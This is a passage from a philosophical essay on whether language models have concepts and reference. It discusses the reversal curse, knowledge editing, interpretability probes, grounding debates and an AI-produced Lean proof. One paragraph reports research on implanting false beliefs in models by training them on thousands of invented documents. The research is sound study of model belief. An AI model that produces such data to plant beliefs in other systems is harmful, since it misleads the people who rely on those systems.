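They found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother), but when given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time.

If A is B, then B is A, and a person who didn't see this would hardly have the concept of identity. But the same models draw the inference easily when the fact is in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. GPT-4 therefore had the disposition to infer "B is A" from "A is B". What it lacked was a way to use a fact stored in its weights as a premise. (The inference also has to be the right one. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the two names does not always give a valid converse. Cats are animals, but animals are not all cats.)

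Later models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When GPT-5 answered without first working through intermediate steps, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the order of the original text and 74% if the question reversed it. Working through intermediate steps cut this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Similarly, people learning a foreign language often find it easier to understand a word than to produce it, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept.

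Wikipedia facts are not a clean test, because a model may have read many of them in both orders elsewhere. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports a controlled experiment using 20,000 facts about a small artificial world designed by Lampinen and colleagues. Models saw all but 200 of the facts in both directions, and those 200 in only one. A model trained with the usual next-token prediction could answer almost none of the 200 in reverse. Models trained to fill in blanks at various points in a sentence could answer nearly all of them, but only if the blanks sometimes covered the name that the reversed question asked for. Even then, the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if it had stored two facts instead of deriving one from the other.

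The failure also depends on the kind of model. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to read from left to right, and found no reversal problem with any amount of training data. It would be strange if a change in reading order gave a system the concept of identity, so the reversal curse looks more like a fact about memory than a sign that a model lacks that concept.

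### Changing one fact

A person who learns that the musician Prince had a brother called Nicholas will conclude that Nicholas had a brother called Prince. Researchers have several ways to give a language model a new "fact" by altering its weights directly. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model's answers to related questions change accordingly. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Across models, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. The edits carried over well to other names for the same person, such as Prince Rogers Nelson, but much less well to facts that followed logically.

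Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to well-known subjects. After edits with a method called AlphaEdit, the model got 21% of the logical consequences right, and 48% of the questions that took one further step from the edited fact, such as what Prince's new brother does for a living. It got none of the questions where it first had to work out that the subject was Prince, such as who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are. The method *SUIT* proposes did only slightly better on the logical consequences and also scored zero on the last kind of question.

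One might object that an edit isn't a fair test of what a model would infer. If a surgeon could rewire a woman's brain so that she answered "Nicholas" when asked for Prince's brother, we wouldn't expect the rest of her beliefs to change to match, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand "brother". Cohen and colleagues' comparison supports this objection. When they left the weights alone and began the prompt by asking the model to imagine that the new fact was true, they got the best results of any method. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets of questions. It did worse on the logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer.

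Ordinary training raises the same difficulty, even though learning from text isn't considered surgery. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), a change to one fact tends to spread to others that the model stores in similar parameters, even if those facts are logically unrelated to it or contradict it. Changes to the weights therefore spread according to similarity, while inference governs much of what happens when a model reads a prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a remedy consistent with this. The researchers had a model draw inferences from facts in a prompt and added them to the training texts, and the trained model then generalised better.

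Researchers can implant a false belief in a model by training it on thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the falsehood for granted. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 such documents with models that only get the falsehood in the prompt, and finds that the prompted models give it up more easily when a user argues back. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many such documents as probably machine-written but still came to accept what they assumed after training on them, whereas a person who thought a newspaper was fabricated would not usually believe it.

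A human belief typically serves as a premise for new conclusions and lasts until there is reason to drop it. In a language model these two features are partly separated, because information in the prompt is more readily available for inference than information in the weights, but less firmly held. This differs from the roles Block had in mind, since his theory describes a thinker whose stored sentences interact with one another. Thinking before answering narrows the difference, because the model can write out a stored fact and then reason from it like anything else in the prompt.

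### Matching structures

Piantadosi and Hill cite several studies in which the relations between a model's representations resemble relations in the world or in human minds. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained only on text recovers much of the geometry of colour, in which orange lies between red and yellow. In the same year, Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples of how words match up with something outside text, and the models could extend the match to other words. Lample and colleagues showed in 2017 that one can align the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without any examples of matching words.

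In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues did something similar with different models, translating vectors for whole texts from one model's space to another's without any paired examples. This could work only if the pattern of relations in the two spaces was largely the same. The result also bears on the earlier worry about symmetry. If a network of concepts had many symmetries, there would be several equally good ways to match it to another network, and a method that used only the pattern of relations couldn't determine which was correct. The networks that models learn seem to be asymmetrical enough for a concept's place in the network to identify it.

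These studies mostly match models to people on the similarity between concepts, and how much this matters depends on the concept. Similarity is much of what there is to know about colours, and it supports some inferences, such as that a shade between red and yellow isn't blue. It is close to useless for "and", "every" or "plus". A model could place PLUS exactly where people place it, near MINUS and SUM, and still be unable to add.

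### A proof that a computer checked

Finding out whether a model has logical concepts requires testing its reasoning directly, and such tests have given mixed results. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Millière and Buckner report that language models make the same kind of mistake. They also describe a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues found that models can form a mechanism for such arguments that works whatever the arguments are about, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. Harman allowed that other considerations can override a person's disposition to infer a conjunction, so an overridden disposition may be enough for having the concept.

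Calderon and colleagues used a stricter standard of consistency, counting a model as knowing a fact only if it correctly answered four differently worded questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

Stronger evidence comes from mathematics. Sophie Huiberts's "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026) discusses the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which had been one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture is about polyhedra, solids with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Going from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner along its edges takes three steps. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners but only 2n sides, and crossing it takes n steps. The conjecture held that for every polyhedron,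 the number of steps needed never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. Huiberts and Gil Kalai ("The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...", November 2026) both report that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof produced by AI. The proof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

The model could not have copied this proof, since nobody had one. To find a long proof, a system must be strongly disposed to make valid and useful moves, even if a checker such as Lean discards its bad steps. If there were ten plausible moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. This counts against the objection that Lean supplied the logic and the model only guessed. Millière and Buckner also mention that the validity of the reasoning models write down before answering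 can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. That is less of a concern here, because the steps of the proof are themselves the answer.

Nobody has seen a polyhedron in 40 dimensions, so mathematicians' concept of one consists largely of what they can infer about it. If a system can prove theorems about such polyhedra, it is hard to name an inferential disposition involving "every", "not" or "number" that the mathematicians have and the system lacks. If roles of this kind are enough to give a person's mathematical concepts their content, an inferentialist has little reason to deny the same content to the system. Such proofs are weaker evidence about CAT or STAMP, since much of those concepts' role lies in seeing cats and posting letters. They also come from a setting that suits models, in which every premise is written out.

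### Commitments and corrections

Brandom would deny that dispositions alone amount to a concept, because they concern what a speaker does and not what she ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, nevertheless think his theory suits language models better than rival theories do. It explains content by the public practice of giving reasons, so one can apply it without first deciding whether a model has intentions. Models also learn to infer "this is a fruit" directly from "this is an apple", with no general premise about apples. Brandom, following Sellars, takes such "material" inferences to be more basic than the rules of formal logic.

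For the norms, Arai and Tsugawa look to the feedback that models get during training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is modelled as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is one half if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points more. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa treat a bad rating as a sanction, like those by which a community enforces its norms. To Brandom's complaint about dispositions they reply that the same practice can look like a set of norms to those who take part in it and like a set of dispositions to someone outside.

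A score of this kind is a poor substitute for a norm of assertion. It ranks any two answers, even if both are false, and it rises with whatever the raters like. Arai and Tsugawa accept that a model would probably give unethical answers if raters consistently scored ethical ones poorly, and they adopt a theory on which truth depends on consensus. But ratings did not make the Hirsch disproof correct. On Brandom's account, someone who asserts something must also give reasons for it when challenged, and withdraw it if she has none, whereas a rating changes the model's weights without any exchange of reasons.

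A conversation with a user comes closer to what Brandom describes. The user can ask a model why it said something or point out a conflict with an earlier answer, and the model can defend the claim or take it back. It may not do so reliably. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that accuracy can decline in long conversations. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only offer possible moves in the game of reasons, and that people decide what standing those moves have. This is plausible for now, at least outside mathematics, because people are the ones who act on a model's claims and bear the blame if the claims are wrong. We can hold a model's statements to the norms for assertion, as we can call a chess program's move illegal, but it doesn't follow that the model has undertaken a commitment.

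Arai and Tsugawa list further difficulties. Brandom starts from whole propositions, while a model computes with continuous vectors. He also reserves concepts for rational beings, and a model may not be one. He includes perception in the practice that gives words their content, so a model that handles only text would fit a more extreme inferentialism that he rejects.

### Whose inferences?

A language model learns from the writing of both astronomers and astrologers. It can go from "Mars is in Aries" to "expect quarrels" when given the start of a horoscope, but it won't when given the start of an astronomy textbook. Berglund and colleagues similarly say of their own experiments that a model might have drawn an inference and still not produce it, because models learn to predict what people would write.

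People can also follow inferences they wouldn't make themselves. Most of us know how a bigot would reason with the word "Boche", and an actor can play an astrologer without believing in horoscopes. But the actor has beliefs of his own apart from the role, and it is less clear what would count as a model's own beliefs. The best candidate is the beliefs of the helpful assistant that developers train it to play by default, although Millière and Buckner mention the worry that a model's answers vary too much from prompt to prompt for it to have stable beliefs.

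For some concepts, it hardly matters whom a model is imitating. Astronomers and astrologers both infer P from "P and Q", so "and" has much the same role for the model in either case. Addition is a little harder. If Smith forgets to carry and gets 28 for 19 plus 19, a model is disposed to answer 28 when imitating him and 38 when answering as the assistant. Guardo asked why a woman's sober answers should fix what she means any more than her answers on LSD, and one could also ask why the assistant's answers should fix what the model means any more than its answers as Smith. The two differ in at least one way, since the assistant can explain Smith's mistake, while the imitation of Smith depends on a prompt that describes it.

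The role of MARS depends more on the choice of character than the roles of "and" and "plus" do. With different ratings, developers could presumably have produced an assistant that believed in astrology and drew an astrologer's conclusions from the position of Mars. But it would still have needed both "and" and "plus" in their ordinary roles to work out where Mars was.

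## Can a language model's concepts refer without senses or experience?

A language model can draw hundreds of conclusions about Mars. Even if this gives its concept MARS a rich inferential role, it doesn't follow that the concept refers to the planet. The permutation argument showed that we can change what a whole network of concepts refers to without changing any inferences. A person can also see Mars, but a model that has learned everything from text seems to have no such link to the planet.

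### An octopus on the line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it works out which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself.

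Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the test meant to expose the octopus. One islander invents a catapult and sends messages about it, which the octopus supposedly can't understand because it has never come across a catapult. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to explain how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. We can still ask whether the octopus's signals mean anything by themselves, or only to the islanders who read them. This version is better because it doesn't depend on predicting what the octopus will get wrong.

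The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had raised a similar problem in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for, such as horses or trees.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view on whether the octopus means coconuts by "coconut", though many people feel sure it doesn't. A clever enough octopus could try to infer what produces the signals, as scientists infer microscopic causes from observable patterns. It might conclude that the senders live among various kinds of objects and use "coconut" to name one kind they eat.

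The octopus in Bender and Koller's story has senses and presumably experiences. It lacks contact with coconuts and, as they stress, any intention to communicate what the islanders would take it to mean. The story therefore can't show that conscious experience is what's missing.

### Thinking without senses

When people say that a language model lacks "grounding", they may mean that it has no sensory input or that it has no conscious experience. A system could have one without the other. A burglar alarm with a camera responds to light, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. In the other direction, Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a "pure thinker", a conscious being that has never had any senses, including bodily ones, and has no mental images. He uses it against this argument:

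1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers rejects the second premise. We can apparently conceive of a pure thinker that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can conceive of in this way is possible unless we find a particular reason to think otherwise, and he finds none convincing. Psychologists have good evidence that sensory representations form part of some concepts, such as RED, but the evidence suggests that they don't form part of mathematical concepts. Putnam's examples suggest that having the concept WATER depends on one's surroundings, but not that having the concept TWO always does.

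To save the premise, someone would have to deny that conceiving of a pure thinker is any guide to whether one is possible, or argue that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses. In that second case, the being we conceive of would only be doing something that resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that if it resembled thinking closely enough, it would be thinking, or at least just as good.

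A pure thinker could also think about itself, about causes and about whatever might be producing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp RED, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama in the way we do, because nothing connects it to him. Chalmers also considers a pure thinker that can send and receive sentences. This thinker could think about Obama by reading about him, much as we think about people we know only from newspapers. If it had a duplicate on Twin Earth, the duplicate would think of XYZ where it thinks of H2O. But the thinker's concept of red would still be incomplete, like that of someone who has always lived in a black-and-white room.

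Chalmers claims only that lacking senses would not prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. Since he imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, he has not shown that thought is possible without experience.

Leading models now take images as well as text, and act through tools such as web browsers. Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection from the senses fragile, because models that take images have much the same architecture as text-only ones. If a sense is just a way of taking in information from outside, these models have senses and the first premise is false of them.

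But adding a camera may change less than it seems to. Chalmers points out that a model receives both images and text as strings of numbers. Someone could write out an image file as text, and a powerful model might handle it almost as well as the image. Why the image should then give the model a sensory concept if the text doesn't is puzzling. Chalmers tentatively suggests that processing the text might also count as a kind of sensing. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that linking the vector for "dog" to vectors for pictures of dogs only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs.

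### Borrowed names

Most of us have never encountered enriched uranium, but we can talk about it. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen think models can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy has heard nothing else about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. The name refers to him because she got it from people who used it for him.

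Their argument has two premises. The first is that a speaker's word refers to whatever it refers to in the community she got it from, even if she couldn't recognise the thing. The second is that a model gets its words from such a community and belongs to it in the way reference requires. If both are true, a model's word "Mars" refers to Mars. The octopus's signals may then refer to coconuts too, because the signals it copies were already used by people who could see coconuts.

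The second premise is more doubtful. Kripke, who developed this account of names, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your word no longer refers to the emperor. A model may have no intentions at all. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch distinguishes two ways to read Kripke's condition. It may require an intention to refer to the same thing, or only that the speaker has no intention to refer to something else. A model without intentions fails the first requirement but meets the second. Koch argues that names in a model's text do refer, even if the model has no mental states.

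A photocopier also passes the second test. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald accept that if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative meaning and extend it to sentences nobody has written before. A program that draws words at random from a library might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that its words would have meanings but the sentence would not, because only luck put the words together. A language model, by contrast, produces sentences readers can understand because it learned from such sentences.

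Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to statistical patterns that correlate with being understandable, not to meaning itself. Suppose all the training texts had been in a language with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but wildly different meanings. The model would plausibly have ended up with exactly the same weights. This is the permutation argument applied to training. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the case and say that the model's words would then have referred to different things, as "water" does on Twin Earth. But they would also have to accept that nothing inside the model helps determine what its words refer to. A child growing up among speakers of that language, by contrast, would have seen different objects when adults said "cat".

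Borrowing doesn't explain new names either. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions. Interpretivists can say that models have them if this explains their behaviour well enough, whether or not they are conscious.

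We also need to distinguish a model's words from its concepts. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a man who knows no French might read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whether the sentences mean anything when he says them is a separate question from what he believes. Similarly, the name "Mars" in a model's output could refer to the planet even if no state inside the model did.

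### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an account of how these internal states, which are vectors, could be about anything in the world independently of how people interpret them. They call this the "vector grounding problem". They start from the teleological theories that many philosophers apply to brains, on which a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have the function of doing so, so it doesn't represent fire. A state that has such a function can fail to perform it, which is how a representation can be wrong.

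Applied to language models, their main argument runs as follows:

1. A state represents some feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system uses it for this reason, and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so.
2. Writers respond to the world, so their texts carry information about it, and a model trained on the texts can come to have states that carry the information too.
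3. When developers reward a model for true answers, they select states that help it get the world right.
4. So some states in such a model represent features of the world.

The rewards come from the training stage in which people compare a model's answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that learning to predict text can be enough in limited domains. A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed states that track the board, apparently because this was an efficient way to predict the next move.

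Neither argument requires senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. For example, a system called CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. They doubt that this training gave any of CLIP's states the function of tracking the world, because CLIP only had to make the right match.

The third premise is open to question. Raters reward answers that they believe to be true. A state that tracked what people believe about uranium would have earned the same rewards as one that tracked uranium, at least where the raters were wrong or couldn't tell. If the state's function is to track the truth because the developers wanted that, then its function depends partly on their intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat a theory of content as a scientific theory. That may be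 fair if we want to explain how a model works, but it doesn't help anyone who asks why a state is about one thing and not another. Rewards for correct sums don't distinguish addition from a quus-like function either, since nobody will reward a sum too long to write down.

Because function depends on history, a model's content does too. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They accept that its states would represent nothing, although it would produce the same text as the trained model.

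Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks absurd results follow if only training on human feedback can make a model's words refer. Suppose a model already answers so well that this training leaves all its weights unchanged. The models before and after training are then identical, but only the second one refers. If people copy both models and share the files online, some copies will refer and others won't, and nobody could tell which by examining them.

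The example is uncomfortable, but anyone who accepts Putnam's conclusion about Twin Earth already agrees that two duplicates can refer to different things. The result is also less extreme if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think, earlier training may have given both models some content. Their claim is about what a model's states refer to, not whether the model understands anything. Anyone who still finds the result absurd has to reject Coelho Mollo and Millière's first premise, and with it the usual teleological theories of what animals and people represent.

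### Bats and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless. In their view, a speaker's words have meaning only if she produces them with certain intentions and beliefs, and language models have neither.

The first premise comes from cases of ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to unambiguous words, arguing that sounds and marks could have meant anything, so something about the speaker must connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another.

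They require little of an intention. Sita needs only a concept of the animal and a thought containing it that explains why she says "bat". She need not think about meaning or conventions. She might be unable to put such an intention into words, and psychologists often describe states of this kind as inaccessible to consciousness. The argument therefore doesn't rest on the claim that models lack experience.

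Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true only of the model's initial vector for the word. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates this vector using the preceding words. The later vectors for "bat" will therefore differ between an answer about flying mammals and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a network of this type can't determine whether its numbers encode English, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But a neuron also passes on electrical pulses in much the same way whether they began in the eye or the ear.

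Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining reason is that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, which resembles their AND-gate objection to role theorists. But Sita's brain states also have many possible interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that one of her concepts refers to the animal and don't explain what makes it do so. If a history of learning does, a model might also have concepts that refer and that explain its words, and it would then have intentions in their undemanding sense. To keep their second premise, they need a theory of content that applies to Sita but not to the model.

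Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful and are so useful. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence about a bat, a passer-by will read it as English, although the ant said nothing. They think we read a model's answers the same way, and that we often learn something true because we choose the most helpful interpretation. This explains why the answers seem meaningful, but not why a model produces text that is true on that interpretation so much more often than an ant does.

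### Combining the answers

Søgaard sorts the views by whether their proponents accept that models grasp relations between expressions, and by where they think reference comes from, if there is any.

| Defended by | Inferential meaning? | Reference through internal structure? | Reference through links to people and texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | No | No | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No | No |
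| Søgaard, in earlier papers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | No | Only after human feedback |
| Søgaard, in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Coelho Mollo and Millière leaves out their argument that predicting text can sometimes be enough.

Søgaard now thinks that both sources contribute, structure mainly for concepts such as colours and links to other speakers mainly for names. He includes structure because he thinks links alone are too easy to acquire. Two models trained on the same texts from different random starting weights might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One might rely on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other only on an association between Benny and doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better, even though both have the same links to the people who wrote the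 texts.

His argument that structure can provide reference is less convincing. He notes that matching vectors without paired examples works for image models as well as for languages, and infers that the vectors carry more than inferential meaning. He calls this "weak" reference because it connects the model to some representation of the world, not to the world itself. He answers Newman's objection, that a matching structure is trivially easy to find, by arguing that the distances between vectors are fixed and many of the relations are recognisable. This makes the match informative, but it doesn't settle what either set of vectors refers to, because the match would be just as good if we shifted the referents of both sets together.

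### A model that feels nothing

None of the columns in the table concerns conscious experience. A defender of phenomenal intentionality will think that this leaves out the most important question. The disagreement comes down to three claims that can't all be true:

1. Nothing inside a system has content of its own unless the system is conscious.
2. Language models are not conscious.
3. Some states inside language models have content of their own.

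Coelho Mollo and Millière, and interpretivists who credit models with beliefs, have to give up the first claim if they accept the second. A defender of phenomenal intentionality who keeps the first claim will usually reject the third. She can still agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that "Mars" in a model's output refers to Mars. She will say that the word got its reference from people whose thoughts were conscious, and that the model only passes it on, as a book does. Inherited reference is therefore not evidence against her view.

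If she rejects the third claim, she has to explain how states without content led to the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. She could borrow Pitt's idea that purely formal processes can conform to contents they don't have, and say that training on the writings of conscious people set up such processes in the model. This position is consistent, but it means a system can do original mathematics without content, so an inferentialist will ask what content would add.

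She could instead reject the second claim and say that the model is conscious. But if she also accepts the determinacy argument that causes, dispositions and roles don't fix the content of experience, she can't tell from the model's behaviour or mechanism what it is thinking about. It might have quus-like thoughts whenever it adds. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside for a related reason, that it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have phenomenal properties if these are basic.

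Krzanowski (2025) concludes in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that even a conscious language model would not necessarily mean anything by its words. Krzanowski's example is a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but the signs mean something only to people who can read them.

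The copier example refutes the idea that any conscious being means whatever it writes, which few philosophers hold. Galen Strawson's example of two people listening to the news in French already allows for a conscious listener who understands nothing. On his view, what matters is the experience of understanding, which the copier also lacks. To refute Strawson, Krzanowski would need a copier who has that experience and still means nothing by the signs. The copier does show that someone who established that a model has experience would still have to establish that the experience is connected to its words in the right way.

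Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks sensitivity to error and to reasons, and commitment to a claim that can be right or wrong for it. He thinks current models lack these too, because their training optimises probabilities rather than truth. This view is hard to maintain for a model that developers reward for correct answers, although rewarding a model for truth may not give it a commitment to truth. Krzanowski does not mention experience in any of these requirements, and he allows that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could in principle meet them.

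## Do interpretability methods measure what a state does or what causes it?

Krzanowski's requirements concern a system's internal organisation. Researchers can examine this far more closely in a language model than in a brain, because they have access to every weight and activation. Interpretability researchers try to explain what such a system is doing in terms people can understand. Much of their work involves finding out what a model's internal states represent, which makes it a practical version of Lewis's problem about Karl.

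According to Chalmers, most theories of how a state gets its content rely on one or both of two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the right conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such an edge is present. Under the use principle, a state represents what its effects are directed at. If turning up a unit's activity makes a model talk about cats, this is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

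Researchers apply the information principle by looking for the inputs that activate a unit, and the use principle by changing the unit's activity and observing the effects. Inferentialists need both kinds of experiment, because Block's conceptual roles extend from sensory input to bodily movement. Suppose a unit is active whenever a model reads a plus sign. It might represent the sign, addition, or only the fact that the text contains arithmetic. To find out which, we have to test what the unit makes the model do with the numbers on either side.

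### Reading a board from a list of moves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the simplest kind of probe gives each possible answer k a score

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts w_k and b_k until the answers match labels that the researchers supply. The model itself stays as it was.

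The best-known example is a network that learned Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2023 without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A move in Othello can turn over the opponent's discs, so who placed a disc doesn't determine its current colour. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board.

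This result shows only that the activations carry information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the network might only have recorded the moves, while the probe learned the rules and used them to work out the board. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give reason to take this worry seriously. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they warn that probes and several other methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. They compare such results with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions.

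Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations. If the probe read a square as black, they altered the activations so that the probe read it as white, and the network then favoured moves that suited a white disc there. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. A record of the moves would not explain that result, so the network was apparently using the information the probe had found.

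Later research qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. According to Millière and Buckner, the network seems to rely on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent procedure for working out the state of the board. It may therefore have something like the concept of a black disc on a particular square without having a general concept of a legal position.

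Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that could tell true statements from false ones and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance. They had probably learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence from Wikipedia. An inferentialist would have tested negations from the start, since a state is a belief that cats are animals partly because it rules out the belief that they are not.

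### When a state counts as a representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three conditions that a pattern of activations should meet before we say it represents some property. Millière and Buckner explain how to test these conditions using subject-verb agreement in English. For example, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

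1. The pattern carries information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones and try it on new sentences.
2. The model uses that information for its task. To test this, they remove the information about number, leave the rest of the activations alone, and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verbs.
3. The pattern can misrepresent the property. To test this, they look at sentences where the model wrongly chose "is". If the probe reads the subject as singular in these cases, and shifting the activations towards plural makes the model choose "are", then a false representation probably caused the mistake.

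The second condition requires the model to use the information that the pattern carries, so it isn't enough for the pattern to have some effect. This ties the information principle to the use principle. Language models have met this condition for grammatical number. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number from a model's activations and found that its verbs no longer agreed reliably with their subjects.

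The third condition is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but that this requirement doesn't help determine what a state's content is. The test also assumes we already know what the state is supposed to represent. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog neuron that fires at flies and sometimes at bees. We could say the neuron misrepresents the bees as flies, or that it correctly represents "fly or bee". They think only the neuron's function could settle this. Smith's habit of forgetting to carry raised the same problem for dispositions, since her answers are mistakes only if something other than her dispositions makes her mean addition.

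### Where a model keeps the Eiffel Tower

Causal tracing starts from the other end, with an answer that the model gives. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for the place where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It has three steps:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", record all its activations, and check that it answers "Paris".
2. Run it again, but scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris".
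3. Repeat the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one place, and see how far the answer "Paris" recovers.

For example, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% in the first run and 10% in the second. If restoring one layer raises the probability to 50%, it recovers half of what was lost:

(50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5

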